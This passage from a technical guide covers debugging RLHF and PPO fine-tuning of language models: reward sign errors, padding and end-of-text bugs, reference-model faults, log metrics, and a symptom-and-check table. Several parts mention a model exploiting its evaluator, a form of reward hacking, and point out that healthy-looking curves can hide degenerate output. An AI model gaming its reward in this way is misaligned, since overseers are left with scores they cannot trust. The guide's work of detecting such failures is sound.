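Suppose the reference model writes an explicit continuation once in a thousand times, and the reward model scores explicit text −5 and everything else 0. At β = 0.5, the correct objective reduces explicit text to one response in 22 million. With both signs flipped, the odds of explicit text are instead multiplied by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and it makes up 96% of responses. The text stays fluent because all explicit continuations get the same score, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. The divergence is 6.4 nats, below the target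 of 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set for their sentiment runs, so the divergence curve would have looked normal.

The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained. They suggest that letting any labeler halt the run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line, could have prevented this.

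A score curve reveals such an error only if the program records the score before the flip. In the example, the reward model's output falls from about 0 to −4.8, but a curve recorded after the flip rises to 4.8 and looks like success. Testing the reward model separately wouldn't find the fault either, since the reward model works correctly. A better test gives the training program one good and one bad response to the same prompt, makes a single small update, and checks that the good response has become more probable relative to the bad one.

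### End-of-text tokens and unfinished responses

Responses in a batch have different lengths, so programs fill the shorter ones with padding tokens. Many models have no padding token, so engineers often use the end-of-text token instead. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work, advise against this. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so it would also ignore the real end-of-text token, and the model would not learn to end its responses.

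Using the same token for padding and end of text can also shift the position at which the program reads the score. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and steps back one position to reach the end-of-text token. If the two tokens are the same, the first match is already the end-of-text token, so the code reads the score one token too early. In one of their examples, the reward model's output is 0.65 at the end-of-text token, 0.24 at the question mark before it and −1.83 at the word before that. Hugging Face's training FAQ still recommends the shared token for generating text, which can work if the program separately records where each response ends.

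Lambert describes a related mistake, in which the program adds the score at the last position of the padded batch instead of at the response's last token. If the program then masks the padding before it computes advantages, short responses never receive their scores. Only the penalty affects them, so training does not push them toward higher scores.

Huang and colleagues give responses that reach the length limit a substitute score of −1, which discourages them only if finished responses usually score higher. Two summaries from their 1-billion-parameter supervised model scored −3.4 and −4.0 under their largest reward model. If training had used those scores, reaching the limit would have raised the score. The symptoms would be responses that grow to the maximum length and a mean score that settles at exactly −1.

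Score normalisation matters because the substitute score of −1 for unfinished responses stays fixed when the other scores shift. Adding a constant to every score, including that one, wouldn't change the optimum, because the constant would cancel in Z. Huang and colleagues, like Stiennon and colleagues, shift the scores so that the human-written summaries average zero. If that average was 4 and the program adds 4 instead of subtracting it, a typical human-written summary scores 8. An unfinished response then scores 9 points lower, and a few of them can dominate a batch.

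Hugging Face's PPO trainer instead has an option, off by default, to subtract a fixed penalty from the score of an unfinished response. With subtraction, shifting all the reward model's scores by a constant does not change the gaps between them. However, the penalized score still depends on the reward model's score for an unfinished response, which the model was never trained to give.

Another optional step, scaling the rewards by their standard deviation without shifting their mean, made Huang and colleagues' summaries shorter and less preferred. At equal lengths, the models with and without this step did about equally well. Someone comparing only overall preference rates could therefore mistake a change in length for a change in quality.

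### Dropout and temperature

If dropout stays on, the log-probabilities differ from one pass to the next. If the noise it adds to each log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two passes has a standard deviation of 0.28, and 47% of the importance ratios fall outside the limits of 0.8 and 1.2 before any update. The noise also makes the KL penalty unreliable, as Huang and colleagues point out.

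A sampling temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable. Ziegler and colleagues built the temperature into the initial model, so sampling and training used the same distribution. If a program applies a temperature of 0.7 to the active model but not to the reference model, the two give different probabilities even when their weights are identical. For a choice between two tokens, probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 become 0.88 and 0.12, which adds 0.022 nats to the divergence. If all 53 tokens of a response were like this, the logged divergence would be 1.2 nats before any training.

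### When the reference model is the wrong one

A program may load the wrong checkpoint as the reference model, for example the pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues observed that their pretrained model kept writing past the point where a summary should end. If the fine-tuned model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.90 at that point and the pretrained model gives it 0.01, the token's log-ratio is 4.5. The penalty then discourages the model from stopping, which fine-tuning taught it to do.

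If the engineer specifies no reference model, Hugging Face's PPO trainer copies the active model. This is safe at the start of a run, but if the run crashes and the engineer restarts it from the latest weights, the trainer can accidentally reset the reference by copying those weights. The divergence then drops from, say, 6 nats to zero, and training continues without the original reference. Specifying the original checkpoint as the reference prevents this.

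A mismatch in the chat template has similar effects. A chat template is the set of markers that identify the user's text and the start of the model's answer. If the reference model runs as a separate service that applies its own template, the two models may receive different prompts. Suppose the reference model begins an answer with a certain word with probability 0.60 when the markers are right, but 0.10 when they are wrong. An active model with the same weights and the right markers then starts with a log-ratio of 1.8 on that word, and the penalty pulls it toward the way the reference model answers a badly formatted prompt. Comparing the token IDs that each model receives reveals the mismatch.

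A more deceptive fault occurs when the reference model is not a separate copy. In Python, the usual language for these programs, assigning a model to a second variable doesn't duplicate its weights:

```
ref = active          # two names for the same weights
ref = copy(active)    # separate weights, which the program then freezes
```

The first line makes every update to the active model also change the reference model. The log-ratio is then log π_θ(y) − log π_θ(y), which is zero for any weights. The table shows an example for one token whose log-probability rises during training.

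| Batch | Log-prob. under active model | Log-prob. under frozen copy | Log-ratio to frozen copy | Log-ratio with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.3 | −1.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −1.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

The logged divergence stays at zero and PPO runs as if β were zero, whatever value the engineer set. A reader who doesn't know this would conclude from the curve that the model has barely moved. In GRPO, small values can appear during a batch if the program stored the reference log-probabilities before the updates, but they return to zero with the next batch. The same fault arises with adapters if the program leaves the adapter on for the reference pass.

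Two tests before training catch most of these problems. First, when the active and reference models have identical weights, the log-ratio of every token should be zero apart from rounding, or slightly further from zero if the active model's log-probabilities come from different generation software. Second, after a deliberate change to one of the active model's weight matrices, the log-ratios should no longer be zero. They will stay at zero if the two models mistakenly share weights, a fault the first test can't detect.

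Neither test finds a mistake that affects both models equally. For example, a network's output at one position gives the probabilities for the next token, so the program has to pair each output with the token one place later. If it doesn't, both models' log-probabilities are for the wrong tokens, but they still match each other. Comparing them with the log-probabilities that the sampler recorded would reveal this error.

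### What the log measures

The current version of Hugging Face's PPO trainer uses these names:

| Quantity | Name in the log | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Score | `objective/scores` | Mean score from the evaluator |
| Total reward | `objective/rlhf_reward` | Mean score minus β times the divergence |
| Divergence from the reference | `objective/kl` | Mean divergence between the active and reference models |
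| Divergence between successive updates | `policy/approxkl_avg` | Approximate distance between consecutive policies |
| Entropy of the rollouts | `objective/entropy` | Minus the log-probability of each whole response, averaged over the batch |
| Entropy during updates | `policy/entropy_avg` | Average spread of the next-token probabilities |
| Clipped fraction | `policy/clipfrac_avg` | Share of policy updates that the clip limits |
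| End-of-text tokens | `val/num_eos_tokens` | Number generated, a guide to how many responses are complete |

The first three quantities can be checked against each other. At β = 0.05 and a divergence of 10 nats, the total reward should be 0.5 below the score. If it is 0.5 above, the penalty has the wrong sign. This comparison would also have exposed the 2019 error if the log contained the evaluator's original score.

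A rising total reward is weak evidence of quality, although Hugging Face advises that it should keep going up if training works as intended. In two of Huang and colleagues' four runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, the total reward rose even though the divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, which at their β of 0.05 took about 2.5 and 4.25 points from the score. GPT-3.5 preferred these models' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The reward model was probably part of the problem. In a separate test, 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's choices only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes.

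Response length affects several of these curves. Rollout entropy is the sum of the entropy at each token in a response. Twenty tokens with an average entropy of 1.0 give 20, and fifty tokens with an average of 0.5 give 25, so the curve rises even though each token choice has become more predictable on average. Total divergence also grows with length, so a fixed healthy range can mislead when responses get longer. Dividing each total by the number of tokens separates changes in length from changes per token.

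Hugging Face's list of PPO metrics doesn't include response length, so an engineer has to add it. Swift, another training library, logs it as `completions/mean_length`. Swift's `completions/clipped_ratio` is the share of responses cut off at the length limit and is unrelated to PPO's clip. Swift omits the divergence from the log when β is zero, so a missing curve doesn't mean the model has stayed close to its starting point.

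Lambert gives rough ranges, which he says vary with the model, task and algorithm. The divergence should rise gradually from 0 to between 2 and 5, and a value that stays at 0 or exceeds 10 is a warning. A clipped fraction of 5–30% is healthy. A fraction above 50% is unhealthy, as is 0% unless there is only one update per batch, when 0% is normal.

A run that is known to work is a better standard than general ranges. In an earlier project, Huang and colleagues tried to match the learning curves of OpenAI's original 2019 code. Hugging Face publishes the curves of a working summarisation run, in which GPT-4o mini preferred the model's summaries 33.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 64.7% after PPO. In its training FAQ, Hugging Face recommends starting from a working example and changing one thing at a time, so that the cause of any new problem is obvious.

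### Why someone has to read the responses

Every curve in the log comes from token probabilities, token counts or the evaluator's scores, and very different texts can produce the same values. The fluent explicit text of 2019, for example, could have produced the same values as text of a very different kind. In Huang and colleagues' two failed runs, the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". A person reading them notices this at once, but the log showed only a high divergence and a rising reward.

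Hugging Face's trainer logs some sample responses at intervals during training. If a fault affects one response in a hundred, ten random samples have only about a 10% chance of including it, so reading the highest-scoring, longest and unfinished responses as well as random ones helps. Converting tokens to ordinary text hides some faults. The token IDs are therefore useful too, because they show whether a response has an end-of-text token and whether the template's markers appear twice.

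### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises and divergence rises sharply | The model exploits the evaluator; the updates are too large; the penalty is missing or has the wrong sign | Compare the total reward with the score minus β times the divergence. If they match, read the highest-scoring responses. If those are good, look for a high clipped fraction. |
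| Divergence stays negative | Sampling settings that the log-probabilities don't include; the log-ratio is subtracted in the wrong order | Sample one batch from the model's unaltered distribution. If the divergence is still negative, check the order of subtraction. |
| Entropy falls to near zero | Responses have shrunk to a few tokens; the evaluator favours one fixed response; the updates are too large | Check response length and entropy per token. Then sample one prompt many times and have people compare the result with responses from the reference model. If a poor response scores highest, suspect the evaluator. |
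| Divergence isn't zero before the first update | Wrong checkpoint, template or temperature; dropout; different generation software | Run the active model twice on the same tokens to detect dropout. Then compare the weights, token IDs and temperatures, and recompute both sets of log-probabilities in the trainer. |
| Divergence stays at exactly zero | The models share weights; the active model isn't learning | Check whether the active model's weights have changed since the start. If they have, check whether the reference model's weights changed with them. |
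| Divergence drops to zero after a restart | The program copied the reference from the resumed model | Compare the reference weights with the original checkpoint. |
| Ratio stays at 1 despite several updates per batch | The program uses stored log-probabilities as the current ones; the learning rate is zero | Recompute the log-probabilities after an update. If they have changed, the program is using the stored ones. |
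| Responses grow to the length limit | The substitute score is too high; the model never learned to stop; the evaluator favours long answers | Compare the scores of finished and unfinished responses, then test whether the model stopped properly before RLHF. |
| Score rises but the text is the opposite of what was wanted | Sign error; reversed preference labels | Score a good and a bad response directly with the evaluator. If the good one scores higher, the error is in the training code. |
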